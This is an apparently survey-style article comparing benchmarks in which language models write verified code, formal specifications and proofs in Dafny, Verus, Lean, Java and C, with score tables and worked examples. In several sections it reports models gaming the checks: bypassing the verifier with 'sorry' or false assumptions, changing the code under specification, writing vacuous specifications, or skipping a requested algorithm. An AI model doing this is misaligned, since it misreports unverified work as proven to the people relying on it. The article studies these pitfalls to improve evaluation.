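Most of this fits in a few lines. For the Verus rerun, they would be: "In Verus, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs, given only the specification and code. It had ten attempts, with error messages, and three hours per problem. It proved 18 at the first attempt. The median cost was $0.92 per proof. The reference proofs were already public." These lines still lack the effort setting and the Verus version.

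## Test code generation from a given specification

Code generation is the only one of the three basic tasks that evaluators can score without a verifier, because they can run the program on tests. The task becomes specification-guided code generation when it requires a proof that the program meets a given specification.

### Code scored by tests alone

VERINA and VeriContest both count a program as correct if it passes every positive test for the problem. The best code score on VERINA in 2025 was 72.6%, by o3, while GPT-5.5 scored 97.51% on VeriContest in 2026. The failures that Ye and colleagues recorded suggest an explanation for this difference other than a year of progress in programming.

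| Model on VERINA | Passed all tests | Failed a test | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.6% | 1.6% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.0 | 66.7% | 2.7% | 30.6% |
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 4.5% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 0.6% | 62.9% |

Of o3's programs that compiled, 97.8% passed every test. The models mostly had trouble with writing Lean rather than solving the problems. In one case, o4-mini had to find the one number in a list that has no duplicate. It correctly chose to XOR all the numbers so that the duplicates cancel out, but it called Int.xor, a function Lean doesn't have. In VeriContest, models write ordinary Rust, so its code score contains much less of this kind of failure.

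The best models' code scores on VeriContest are also too close to 100% to tell the models apart. GPT-5.5 passed 98.4% of the LeetCode problems rated "hard" and a slightly lower percentage of the easy ones.

A test suite misses a bug that none of its tests trigger. Another VERINA task gives two lists. For each number in the first, the program must find that number in the second and return the first larger number after it, or −1 if there is none. The program o4-mini wrote finds the number and checks the next element. If that element isn't larger, the program continues as if it hadn't found the number. When the second list is 3, 2, 1, 4, the answer for 2 should be 4, but the program returns −1. When it is 1, 2, 3, every answer is right. The program failed because one of VERINA's tests uses 3, 2, 1, 4. It would have passed a suite in which the second list was always increasing.

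### What a specification does to the code

When code is scored only by tests, adding the reference specification to the description improves results on VERINA but not on VeriContest. Xie and colleagues found that all ten models did best on VeriContest with the description alone and worst with the specification alone.

| Model on VeriContest | Description | Specification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
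| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 77.44% | 84.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 77.24% | 80.62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 80.62% | 89.86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84% | 82.01% | 83.80% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.50% | 43.94% | 51.59% |

Xie and colleagues suggest that models were trained on many programming problems in English but few pairs of specifications and programs. Verus specifications also use mathematical integers, which have no size limit and exist only for reasoning. Models often copied these types into the program, where they are not allowed. Such mistakes and other syntax errors made up 99.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's failures when it had only the specification.

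Syntax explains only part of the increase in failures. With the description alone, Claude Opus 4.7 failed 46 problems in total. With the specification added, it failed 195, and about 85 of those programs compiled but gave wrong answers. The specification must therefore have led the model to worse algorithms or misreadings in some cases.

Several differences could explain why VERINA's result was the opposite. In Lean, the specification and the program use the same types, so a specification gives the model valid Lean to imitate. This could help because most VERINA failures were compilation errors. Some VERINA specifications also leak the answer. GPT-5.5 already scored within 2.5 points of the maximum from the description, so a specification could add little. Nobody has separated these explanations. An easy first step would be to report compilation errors and wrong answers separately, with and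 without the specification.

### Why the combined score is not a product

In specification-guided code generation, the model chooses the program it has to prove correct. For a sorting task, it could write insertion sort, which puts each element into its place in an already sorted list and can be proved correct with a short induction. A faster method such as quicksort would usually need a longer proof. In the proof generation task, the model has to prove that the program supplied by the benchmark is correct.

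This is why multiplying a coding score by a proving score doesn't give the combined score. Suppose a model writes correct code for 90 of 100 problems and can prove 40 of the 100 reference programs correct. The product is 36%. With those same two scores, the model might prove 60 of its own 90 programs if it writes simple ones, or only 20 if it writes clever ones that it can't reason about, so its combined score could be 60% or 20%.

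The combined task therefore measures whether a model can choose a program with its proof in mind. It also lets the model use failed proof attempts to find and fix bugs in the program.

*Vero* tests the effect of this freedom by running its repository tasks both with the reference code supplied and with the agent writing its own. On some tasks, agents avoided a hard-to-verify reference algorithm by writing a simpler one. On harder tasks, their rewrites broke existing proofs or stopped other parts of the repository from compiling.

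Results from Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that the freedom to write the code doesn't always help a model. Claude Opus 4.1 verified 89.2% of DafnyBench's 782 programs when it only had to add the missing hints. It scored 67.0% on 443 tasks made from the same source that required it to write the code too. The task sets, prompts and attempt limits differed, so the 22-point gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of having to write the code.

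### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues built the largest benchmark for this task, with 12,504 specifications. They took problems from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries, and removed any code and proofs. They also used language models to translate many of the specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They count 6,174 of the tasks as new, including translations.

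One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, least significant digit first. The file defines what a valid list is and how to convert one to an ordinary number. The specification requires the result to be a valid list whose value is the sum of the two input values. The model fills in the program, the proof and any helper functions it needs. Software then checks for known ways of bypassing the verifier, such as assuming a false statement, and runs the verifier on the complete file. If either check fails, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to five attempts, or ten for the large-number arithmetic tasks.

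| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications collected | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
| Tasks in the main results | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| At least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% are in the last row. They count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, so they overstate what someone using a single model could have expected. The models' ranking also depends on the language. GPT-5 mini was level with GPT-5 in Dafny but solved less than a third as many tasks in Lean.

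Lean's low score partly reflects the mix of tasks. About a quarter of the Lean tasks come from the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library for Python, and state their specifications in a format that was new to Lean at the time. The nine models together solved 7.6% of them. In Dafny, the models solved 77.9% of the tasks from the same source. Without the NumPy tasks, the combined Lean score would have been about 33%.

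The Lean results are also out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models. Under a procedure like the original one, without extended reasoning, the leading American models had barely improved. But when GPT-5.4 worked as an agent able to search Lean's mathematical library, with up to 50 model calls per task, it solved 95.0%. This can't be compared with GPT-5's 17.9% because the subset is too different from the full set. Yao used the same tasks for both procedures, though, and most of the gain came with the agent.

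Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether an English description helps when the model already has the specification. They used only the tasks from VERINA, in Dafny and Verus.

| Model | Dafny, specification only | Dafny, with description | Verus, specification only | Verus, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.4% | 68.8% | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.2% | 66.9% | 26.2% | 22.4% |
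| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8% | 68.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| At least one of nine models | 87.3% | 86.6% | 46.8% | 37.8% |

Adding the description produced no statistically significant improvement, and scores were slightly lower on average. With about 156 tasks per language, even GPT-5's eight-point drop in Verus could be due to chance. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit on these tasks but doesn't show that descriptions lower scores.

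In VeriContest, by contrast, adding the description to the specification improved every model's code. VeriContest scored that code with tests, whereas the vericoding tasks also require a proof, which may explain the difference. Bursuc and colleagues report that models wrote programs easily and struggled mainly with the proofs. A description can help a model work out what to program without helping it find an invariant.

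### The same problems in three languages

The vericoding results can't show how much harder one language is than another, because the tasks differ and some translations changed what a specification requires. Zhao and colleagues designed AlgoVeri to avoid both problems. Experts wrote its 77 matched specifications, all for textbook algorithms, and gave even the helper definitions the same meaning in each language.

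One task asks for the first position in a sorted array where the element is at least as large as a target. In all three languages, the result must lie between 0 and the length of the array, with every earlier element smaller than the target and every later one at least as large. Zhao and colleagues' sample solutions show how the work still differs:

- In Dafny, the solution is a loop with three invariants and one assertion.
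- In Verus, it needs similar invariants, but also a proof block that converts the machine's index into a mathematical integer and applies the fact that the array is sorted.
- In Lean, it is a recursive function that carries a proof about the elements already checked, and the solution spells out the argument for each case.

Matching the specifications rules out an easier contract as the cause of a gap between languages. But the models may still have seen more of one language in training, or the specification may look more natural in one than in another.

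The table gives two scores for each language. The first is the share of solutions the verifier accepted. The second is the share that also passed a language model's check for cheating and for use of the requested algorithm.

| Model | Budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 rounds | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 rounds | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
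| GPT-5 mini | 15 rounds | 41.6% / 30.5% | 7.8% / 6.5% | 5.2% / 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 runs of 15 rounds | 44.2% / 28.6% | 13.0% / 10.4% | 26.0% / 14.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that Dafny is the easiest of the three for current models, and every row supports that. The order of Verus and Lean is less clear. Gemini 3 Flash scored three times as high in Verus as in Lean, but GPT-5.3 Codex had the same final score in both, and GPT-OSS-120B did better in Lean. Each problem is worth 1.3 percentage points, so some of these differences amount to only a few problems.

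The drop from the first score to the second has two causes, which an evaluator should count separately. Some solutions bypassed the verifier, for example with Lean's "sorry", and so proved nothing. Others had valid proofs but implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Stricter verifier settings would catch the first kind without a language model's judgement.

Models did reasonably well on sorting and basic data structures but much worse on graph algorithms and advanced data structures, especially in Verus and Lean. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to properties that involve the whole structure. In a red-black tree, a self-balancing search tree, it is fairly easy to prove that one rotation preserves the order of nearby elements, but proving that an insertion is correct requires showing that every path through the tree still has the same number of black nodes.

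The errors that remained after repeated repair also depended on the language. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash fixed most syntax and type errors within a few rounds and used the remaining rounds to work on the logic, nearly tripling its score over 15 rounds. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end. In Lean, the model kept citing lemmas that don't exist, and it often couldn't complete the proof even when it used real ones.

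These gaps reflect the models of late 2025 and early 2026, not permanent properties of the languages. Serbanuta and colleagues have since had agents prove every VeriContest theorem in Lean, although those agents were given the code. Rerunning AlgoVeri with current agents would show whether the gaps persist when the agents also have to write the program.

A higher score in Dafny may also come with a weaker guarantee about the software that eventually runs. For example, a binary search repeatedly computes the midpoint of two positions. Dafny's integers have no size limit, so a program can add the positions and halve the result. In Verus, positions have a fixed size and the sum might not fit, so the model must either prove that it does or write the calculation differently, such as by adding half the distance between the positions to the lower one. Dafny and Verus also rely on the Z3 solver being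 correct, and researchers have found bugs in it. Lean's final check depends on a much smaller program.

### Trivial and slow programs that verify

If a specification is too weak, a model can satisfy it with a program that does almost nothing. Bursuc and colleagues excluded the 4,006 usable FVAPPS tasks from their main Lean results because those specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the FVAPPS tasks, compared with 17.9% of the other Lean tasks. The researchers also inspected five successful solutions from each source in each language, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations.

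A model that returns a trivial program in such a case has completed the task as specified, so the fault is in the benchmark. Running tests after the verifier accepts a program can expose this fault. For example, a removeElement program that always drops the last element satisfies a postcondition about length alone but fails the test that removes position 2. Bursuc and colleagues point out that the tests have to stay hidden from the model, or it can write a program to fit them.

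Benchmark authors can also look for weak specifications in advance. For some of AlgoVeri's hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues used Lean to show that dropping any one condition would allow unintended behaviour. For instance, a sorting specification that doesn't require the output to keep the same elements accepts any sorted list. They also proved that each condition can be satisfied on its own, but this check could miss two conditions that contradict each other.

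Even a specification that describes the output perfectly usually doesn't limit the running time. One AlgoVeri task is Union-Find, a data structure that records which items belong to the same group. The standard version uses path compression, which shortens the links between items during a lookup to make later lookups faster. Models sometimes left it out. The answers are the same without it, so a specification that covers only the answers can't require it.

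The proof requirement can make this problem worse, since the easiest program to verify is often slow. VeriContest's time limit catches slow programs only if some of the test inputs are large. AlgoVeri's language-model check can detect a missing technique without running the program, but it can also be wrong, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as a safeguard alongside the verifier. An evaluator who cares about usable software should therefore report both how many programs the verifier accepted and how many of those also pass hidden tests within a time limit.

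## Test specification inference from existing code

Most existing software has no formal specification. In specification inference from code, the model gets a program, writes a specification for it and proves that the program meets the specification. The code gives the model a lot of information, but if the code has a bug, the model may write that bug into the specification.

Tools for this task are older than the benchmarks. Before language models, Houdini generated candidate conditions from templates and deleted those that a verifier could refute, while Daikon guessed conditions from values recorded as a program ran. AutoSpec (2024) splits a C program into parts, asks a language model to specify each one, and revises the result until the verifier accepts it. SpecGen (2025) also uses a verifier's feedback, on Java programs, and then tries small changes to specifications that still fail.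 SAFE (2025) generates specifications and proofs for Rust as training data, and filters the specifications with tests. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that, apart from SAFE's filter, all of these language-model tools treat the verifier's acceptance as success.

### What the code does and what it should do

Suppose a programmer writes removeElement as a loop that fills a result one element shorter than s. At each position i, the loop should copy s[i] if i is less than k, and s[i + 1] otherwise, but the programmer mistakenly writes "less than or equal to k". For the array 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and k = 2, the program returns 1, 2, 3, 5, removing the element at position 3 instead of position 2.

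A model that sees only this code might write the following postcondition:

- the result has one element fewer than s;
- at every position i of the result up to and including k, result[i] = s[i];
- at every later position i of the result, result[i] = s[i + 1].

This specification describes the program exactly, and a model can prove that the program meets it, but it is the wrong specification for removeElement. It accepts 1, 2, 3, 5 and rejects the right answer, 1, 2, 4, 5, so it is neither sound nor complete. The right tests expose the error, and Ye and colleagues use 1, 2, 3, 5 as a negative test in an example of their scoring code. A test with k = 4 would miss the error because the faulty program gives the right answer for the last position.

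If the model also had the English description, it might write the correct postcondition instead. It could then never finish the task, because no one can prove that the program meets a postcondition it violates. An evaluator who counts only verified results would fail this model and pass the one that copied the bug. VERINA avoids this problem by using only correct reference programs, so its scores don't measure whether a model would copy a bug.

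Describing actual behaviour can still be useful, for example to a team that wants its rewrite of an old program to behave identically. But as *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) points out, a specification that captures faulty code precisely can't reveal the fault.

*SpecProbe* (2025) gives an example from a Java library. According to its documentation, one method consumes a quoted string, so it should move a position marker past the text it reads. One branch returned text that looked right but didn't move the marker. A postcondition based on the documentation catches this bug by requiring the marker to advance. However, *Intent Formalization* (2026) cites an experiment in which postconditions that models wrote from descriptions caught only one in eight real Java bugs.

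### Empty, copied and overfitted answers

A verifier accepts several kinds of specification that are useless or misleading.

| Answer | Why it verifies | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A postcondition that is always true, or none at all | Every program meets it | Wrong outputs, which it should reject |
| A precondition that no input meets | There is nothing left to prove | Valid inputs, which it should accept |
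| A copy of the code | The two sides of the proof are the same | A comparison with the code, or a trial on faulty code |
| A detail that is true of this program but not required | The program does behave that way | Other outputs that the description allows |
| A specification for code that the model has changed | The verifier checks the changed code | A comparison with the original file |

A postcondition can look meaningful even when it is always true. In the Java example, an earlier tool generated a postcondition meant to require that the position marker had advanced. But it compared the marker's final position with that same position minus the length of the returned text, so it holds whenever the text isn't empty, wherever the marker ends up.

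Specifications that copy the code are harder to catch with tests. For the correct removeElement, a model could write a postcondition that the result equals the output of the same library call the code uses. This postcondition is sound and complete, so it passes all of VERINA's tests, and the proof is as trivial as with a leaking specification. Ye and colleagues looked for such copies by hand and found none, perhaps because they prompted models for constraints on behaviour. An evaluator can also detect copying by giving the model a faulty program, since a specification that copies faulty code will fail the tests.

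*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a generated specification that includes an unnecessary detail of the code. One of the paper's Dafny programs searches an array for a value. According to its comment, the program should return any position where the value occurs, or −1 if there is none. The code scans from the left, so it always returns the first occurrence, and in one attempt Claude Opus 4.5 made returning the first occurrence a requirement. Dafny accepted the specification, although it rules out correct programs that search from the right.

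To catch specifications that are too strong, Faria and colleagues use claims that should not be provable. For a search for the value 3 in the array [3, 2, 1, 3], a correct specification allows position 0 or 3. If Dafny can prove from the specification alone that the answer is 0, the specification wrongly excludes position 3.

Faria and colleagues tested the whole combined task by giving models 110 programs with comments and test assertions and having them write the specifications and everything Dafny needed for the proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel with feedback from Dafny, succeeded on 98.2% within eight attempts. The researchers then compared the specifications with expert versions by hand and found 106 of the 110 equivalent. In the other four, a postcondition was too strong or a precondition too permissive, and each time the specification matched the code rather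 than the comment. One, for example, allowed an empty array because the code could handle it. When the researchers added claims that should fail, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four.

### Spec-Harness

Misu and colleagues built Spec-Harness to measure how much of a Java method's behaviour a verified specification captures. They ran Houdini, Daikon and six language models on 782 methods, using 11 prompts from SpecGen, AutoSpec and FormalBench. The models saw only the code, with classes and methods renamed so that a name like BinarySearch couldn't reveal the purpose. The verifier, OpenJML, accepted 14,936 of the resulting specifications.

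Misu and colleagues found no postcondition in 22.7% of these outputs, and 1,888 were the original method with no specification added. In 5.6%, the model had changed the code.

Other specifications were too strict in one part and too loose in another. For example, one method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model's precondition allowed only characters from "A" to "z" in the standard character order, which excludes valid inputs such as "+". Its postcondition required only that a lowercase letter produce some uppercase letter, so "a" could become "Q". A single overall score wouldn't show that the precondition needs to be loosened and the postcondition tightened, so Spec-Harness gives four scores.

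| Spec-Harness score | What the specification faces | Fault that lowers the score | VERINA's word for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | right outputs | rejects them | incomplete |
| Postcondition completeness | altered outputs | accepts them | unsound |
| Precondition correctness | valid inputs | rejects them | unsound |
| Precondition completeness | inputs on which the method fails | accepts them | incomplete |

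For each postcondition check, the software replaces the method body with one fixed input and output. It then uses OpenJML to try to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that it rejects the pair. Precondition checks work the same way with an input alone. Only a completed proof counts as a result, and the score excludes undecided checks.

Of the verified specifications, 65.2% scored at least 0.75 for postcondition correctness, but only 35.6% did so for both correctness and completeness. The verifier's acceptance can be very misleading. Houdini had the highest verification rates, 94.2% and 66.9% on the two sets of methods, but only 2% and 0% of its specifications reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores. The verifier never refutes a candidate precondition, so Houdini keeps contradictory ones. In 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition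 rejected every valid input.

The scores are approximate. Two experienced Java programmers judged 100 specifications, and the results of applying the 0.75 threshold to the two postcondition scores matched their judgments on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs, so the postcondition scores shouldn't be used alone.

The scores are also useful while a model is writing specifications. When the coding agent Codex had Spec-Harness as a tool, the share of methods for which its specifications verified and reached the threshold rose from 60% to 75% on one set of 120 methods and from 25% to 41% on another. The final scores used tests that the agent had not seen. Claude Code improved too, but its verification rate fell from 68% to 45% on the harder set, partly because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

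Spec-Harness gets its expected outputs by running the method, so it checks a specification against what the code actually does. Given the faulty removeElement, it would treat 1, 2, 3, 5 as the right output and score the specification that describes the bug as correct.

### When the code is wrong

Testing whether specifications capture intended behaviour requires faulty programs and a statement of what they should do. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs submitted to programming contests. They gave three models each program and its English requirement, without indicating which programs were faulty. Each model wrote a specification for each program in one attempt, with extended reasoning switched off. The verifier Frama-C then checked each program against the specifications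 written for it.

The program here doesn't do what the requirement asks, so a good specification should fail verification. Wang and colleagues used up to 40 test cases per specification to work out why each specification passed or failed.

| Result on 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax or types | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Fails verification, classed as correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
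| Fails verification, classed as wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Fails verification, not classified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Verifies because it follows the bug | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Verifies because it is too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |

Each model wrote a specification classed as correct for about a quarter of the programs. The true share could be higher, because in a sample of 50 specifications from GPT-5.5, the tests classed 7 as correct while human reviewers counted 15. It could also be lower, because a specification only has to reject a little over 40% of the wrong results to be classed as correct, and nothing checks that it accepts right ones.

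The last two rows are a more reliable count of false assurances because they depend on Frama-C's verdict. GPT-5.5's specifications verified for 3.7% of the faulty programs and 25.2% of the correct ones, so a pass was reasonable evidence that the code was correct. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 9.2% and 14.6%, so a pass was much weaker evidence.

Repairing specifications with the verifier's feedback can make them worse. A failed verification is a reason to revise the specification if the code is correct, but if the code is faulty, the specification may be right, and revising it can bring it closer to the buggy behavior. Wang and colleagues let a language model stop the revisions when it judged that the specification matched the requirement. Even so, GPT-5.5's share of correct specifications peaked after one round of repair and then fell.

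The correct programs show why verification rates favour specifications that describe the code. Across the three models, 22.7% of specifications written from the code alone verified, compared with 18.5% when the models also had the requirement. One requirement defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, and the program computes the total as 2n(n − 1) + 1. With only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When it also had the requirement, the model defined the total step by step. Frama-C couldn't prove that this definition matched the formula, because that takes induction, so the specification closer to the requirement counted as a failure.

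### Does code help a model that has the description?

Ye and colleagues tested specification inference from code on VERINA's specification task, without asking for proofs. Every model received the English description, and in some runs also received code or an English summary of the code's behaviour.

| Added to the description | o4-mini | GPT 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.0% | 42.6% | 45.0% |
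| Reference code | 50.6% | 43.9% | 43.3% |
| Model-written code | 50.7% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| Summary of reference code | 53.2% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| Summary of model-written code | 52.6% | 41.8% | 37.4% |

The reference code changed the scores by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, or about one to three of the 189 problems. Ye and colleagues suggest that long code may distract models or lead them to write overly restrictive specifications.

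The results with summaries don't support this explanation well. If implementation details were the problem, models should do better with a summary that omits them than with the code. o4-mini did, but GPT 4.1 did equally well with both, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored six points lower with the summary. Ye and colleagues say the summaries can also be detailed and confusing. If so, the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of a bad summary.

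A simpler explanation is that the code added little information. VERINA's rewritten descriptions already contain what a specification needs, and the prompt includes an instruction to base the postcondition on the description. Model-written code, which is less reliable, had as little effect as the reference code.

Results from real software fit this explanation. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested models on writing postconditions for 420 Python and Java methods from open-source projects. A set of postconditions succeeded if it held in every test of the original method and rejected every deliberately broken version.

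| Model | Comment only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 29.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0% | 23.4% | 23.7% |

Here the code helped a lot, and the comment added almost nothing. The comments average about 45 words, whereas VERINA's median description has 110 and covers a much simpler program. The scoring also favours code, because Zhang and Zhai take the original method's behaviour as correct. Code therefore helps when the description leaves out something the score depends on, but neither experiment shows that it is useful or useless in general.

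### When to supply the description

A benchmark can leave out the description if the task is only to state what a program does and the answer is scored against the program's behaviour. Such a benchmark should also remove names and comments that hint at the program's purpose, as Misu and colleagues did.

If the score depends on intended behaviour, the benchmark has to supply a description of that behaviour, even when all the code is correct. A model can't infer from the array search that any matching position is acceptable, or from code that can handle an empty array whether callers may pass one.

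*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives models HumanEval's reference programs as well as the descriptions, so its best score, 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, is not comparable with scores from descriptions alone. The score is also weak evidence of how many specifications were wrong, because a specification passed only if the model also proved that it accepts the test cases. Only 30.49% of the human-written specifications passed when the same model wrote their proofs.

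A benchmark that supplies descriptions should also include faulty programs. Each problem could appear once with correct code and once with a plausible bug. In both cases, the model would have to write a sound and complete specification. It would then have to prove that the code meets the specification or, for the faulty version, give an input on which the code violates it. For the faulty removeElement, the array 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with k = 2 would be enough. A model that describes whatever code it sees would get credit only for the correct versions.

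## Test end-to-end generation from a description alone

In end-to-end generation, the model writes the code, specification and proof from the description alone. The evaluator must decide whether the model writes the specification or the code first, and which specification the proof must be about. The choice of specification matters more, because even a valid proof can be worthless if it is about the wrong specification.

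### Which part the model writes first

Ye and colleagues consider having the model write the specification first, write the code first, or write each without seeing the other. They chose the last option for VERINA. A mistake in one part then can't pass directly into the other, although the model may still misread the description the same way both times.

In CLEVER and in the Self-Spec protocol of Qian and colleagues, the model writes the specification first. This gives it a precise statement to follow when writing the code, but any misreading of the description carries over into the code. Such errors don't change CLEVER's end-to-end score, because a problem with a wrong specification has already failed, but they can make the code stage look weaker than it is. Because the specification comes first, a slow equivalence proof also leaves less of CLEVER's 600 seconds for the code.

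VeriGen-C, the system in Wang and Sun's *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), writes a C program from the description, then writes the specification from both the description and the program. Wang and Sun argue that the form of the code determines whether a verifier can prove anything about it. One of their example programs finds the first position of a value in an array. The verifier Frama-C timed out on a version that moves a pointer through the array and returns from inside the loop, but it proved all 24 conditions for a version that keeps the current position and the answer in named variables, which the loop invariants can refer to.

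A specification written after the code may describe the program's bugs. VeriGen-C can also revise the specification when verification fails, which risks making it weaker and so easier to satisfy. Wang and Sun therefore check at the end that the specification still contains something substantial from the description.

VeriContest sets no order. The model returns one complete Rust program with its specification and proof, all in a single answer.

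### Why the model's own specification is a risky target

It can be a mistake to accept a solution just because the verifier confirms that the model's code meets the model's specification. Xie and colleagues show this with LeetCode 34, the task of finding a target's first and last positions in a sorted array.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program that uses two binary searches. Its postcondition required only that the result have two entries, and its precondition didn't require the array to be sorted. Verus accepted the proof, and the program passed every test. But the proof establishes almost nothing about whether the program does the task, since a program that always returns two zeros would satisfy the same specification.

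GPT-5.5 wrote a better specification, which required a sorted array as input and required the returned positions to lie inside the array and hold the target. But Verus rejected the program because the proof didn't use the array's sorted order to show that every element left of the midpoint is smaller than the target. A score based only on whether the verifier accepts the program would pass Opus 4.7 and fail GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 made the more serious attempt.

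A set of results can consist mostly of programs with empty specifications. In *VERIFIED BUT VACUOUS*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran a 2025 pipeline by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula with Claude Opus 4.7. The model writes a Dafny program, which software then translates into Python. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The model was following its prompt, whose worked example also has no postcondition. The example instead lists expected outputs as runtime checks, which Dafny assumes rather than proves. As Vempaty and colleagues point out, the mistake is using the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

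A detailed specification can make the proof just as trivial if it copies the code, like the removeElement postcondition that repeats the library call.

### Four ways to tie the proof to the task

The benchmarks prevent these trivial successes in different ways.

| Benchmark | What the proof must show | How the benchmark judges the model's specification |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | the code meets the reference specification | proof or tests against the reference |
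| CLEVER | the code meets the reference specification | a proof that it is equivalent to the reference |
| VeriContest | the code meets the model's specification | proof, tests or expert comparison with the reference |
| Self-Spec | the code meets the model's specification | a solver compares it with a hidden list of obligations |

VERINA's rule makes such copying pointless, but it also means that a successful run yields code, a specification and a proof that isn't about that specification. If the specification was judged correct only by testing, as nearly all were, nobody has proved that the model's code meets it.

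CLEVER closes this gap, because its two proofs together establish that the code meets the model's specification too.

### How an equivalence proof transfers correctness

Let R(f) mean that program f meets the reference specification on every input, and let G(f) mean that it meets the generated one. CLEVER's equivalence theorem is that, for every program f,

R(f) ⇔ G(f).

Suppose the model has also written a program c and proved R(c). The rest takes three steps:

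1. The theorem holds for every program, so it holds for c, which gives R(c) ⇔ G(c).
2. The correctness proof supplies R(c).
3. G(c) follows.

CLEVER's addition problem, the only one that any system solved end to end in 2025, is a simple example. The program c returns x + y. To prove R(c), Lean substitutes x + y for f(x, y) in the reference specification, f(x, y) − x − y = 0, and simplifies the left side to zero. The equivalence theorem then proves that the program meets the generated specification, c(x, y) = x + y. This is obvious here, but the same three steps work when both specifications are long and look very different.

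The transfer also works in reverse. A model could prove G(c), which for addition is true by definition, and use the equivalence theorem to obtain R(c). Moving a proof from the generated specification to the reference this way needs only the soundness half of the equivalence, G(f) ⇒ R(f), while the opposite direction needs only the completeness half, R(f) ⇒ G(f).

Suppose the reference specification for an array search allows any matching position, while the generated one requires the first. The generated specification is sound but incomplete. A program that provably meets it also meets the reference, but CLEVER would reject the generated specification because it isn't equivalent to the reference.

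The theorem also shows why copying doesn't help in CLEVER. Suppose the generated specification requires only that f give the same output as c on every input. Then G(c) is trivially true. But if the model proves the equivalence, step 1 and G(c) together give R(c), so the difficult reasoning needed to prove the code correct must still be done in the equivalence proof.

Tests can't support this kind of transfer, because a generated postcondition might agree with the reference on every test and still accept a wrong output for some untested array. A program could return that output and provably meet the generated specification while violating the reference. This could happen in VeriContest, which usually uses tests or expert judgment to evaluate the postcondition. Xie and colleagues also run the code on tests, so such an error is less likely to go unnoticed.

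### Grading a specification against hidden obligations

In VeriCodeBench, Qian and colleagues freeze the specification as soon as the model has written it. The model then writes code to meet it and can repair only the code and the proof hints, so it can't drop a postcondition that turns out to be hard to prove.

The benchmark's authors have broken each task's intended behaviour into separate obligations, which the model never sees. A solver checks each one:

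- The model covers a required precondition if that precondition implies one or more of the model's own.
- The model covers a required postcondition if one or more of its own postconditions imply it.

A problem counts as a joint success if the specification covers every obligation and the verifier accepts the code. In one Python task, a function should return x if a flag is true and y otherwise. Claude Sonnet 5's first specification covered only the true case, which is one of the two obligations. A program that always returned x would have met that specification.

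With one attempt per problem, the verifier accepted 71.0% of programs on average across four models and four languages, but joint success averaged only 44.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average joint success, 60.3%, with scores ranging from 30% in C to 76% in Python. Its scores for the four languages average 59.8%, so the published figures disagree slightly.

Qian and colleagues also built CodeNova, which has the model list the task's constraints before writing the specification and then repair its code using the verifier's messages. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's joint success to 65.5%. When CodeNova used the reference specifications instead of writing its own, the verifier accepted 91% of its C programs and all of its programs in the other three languages.

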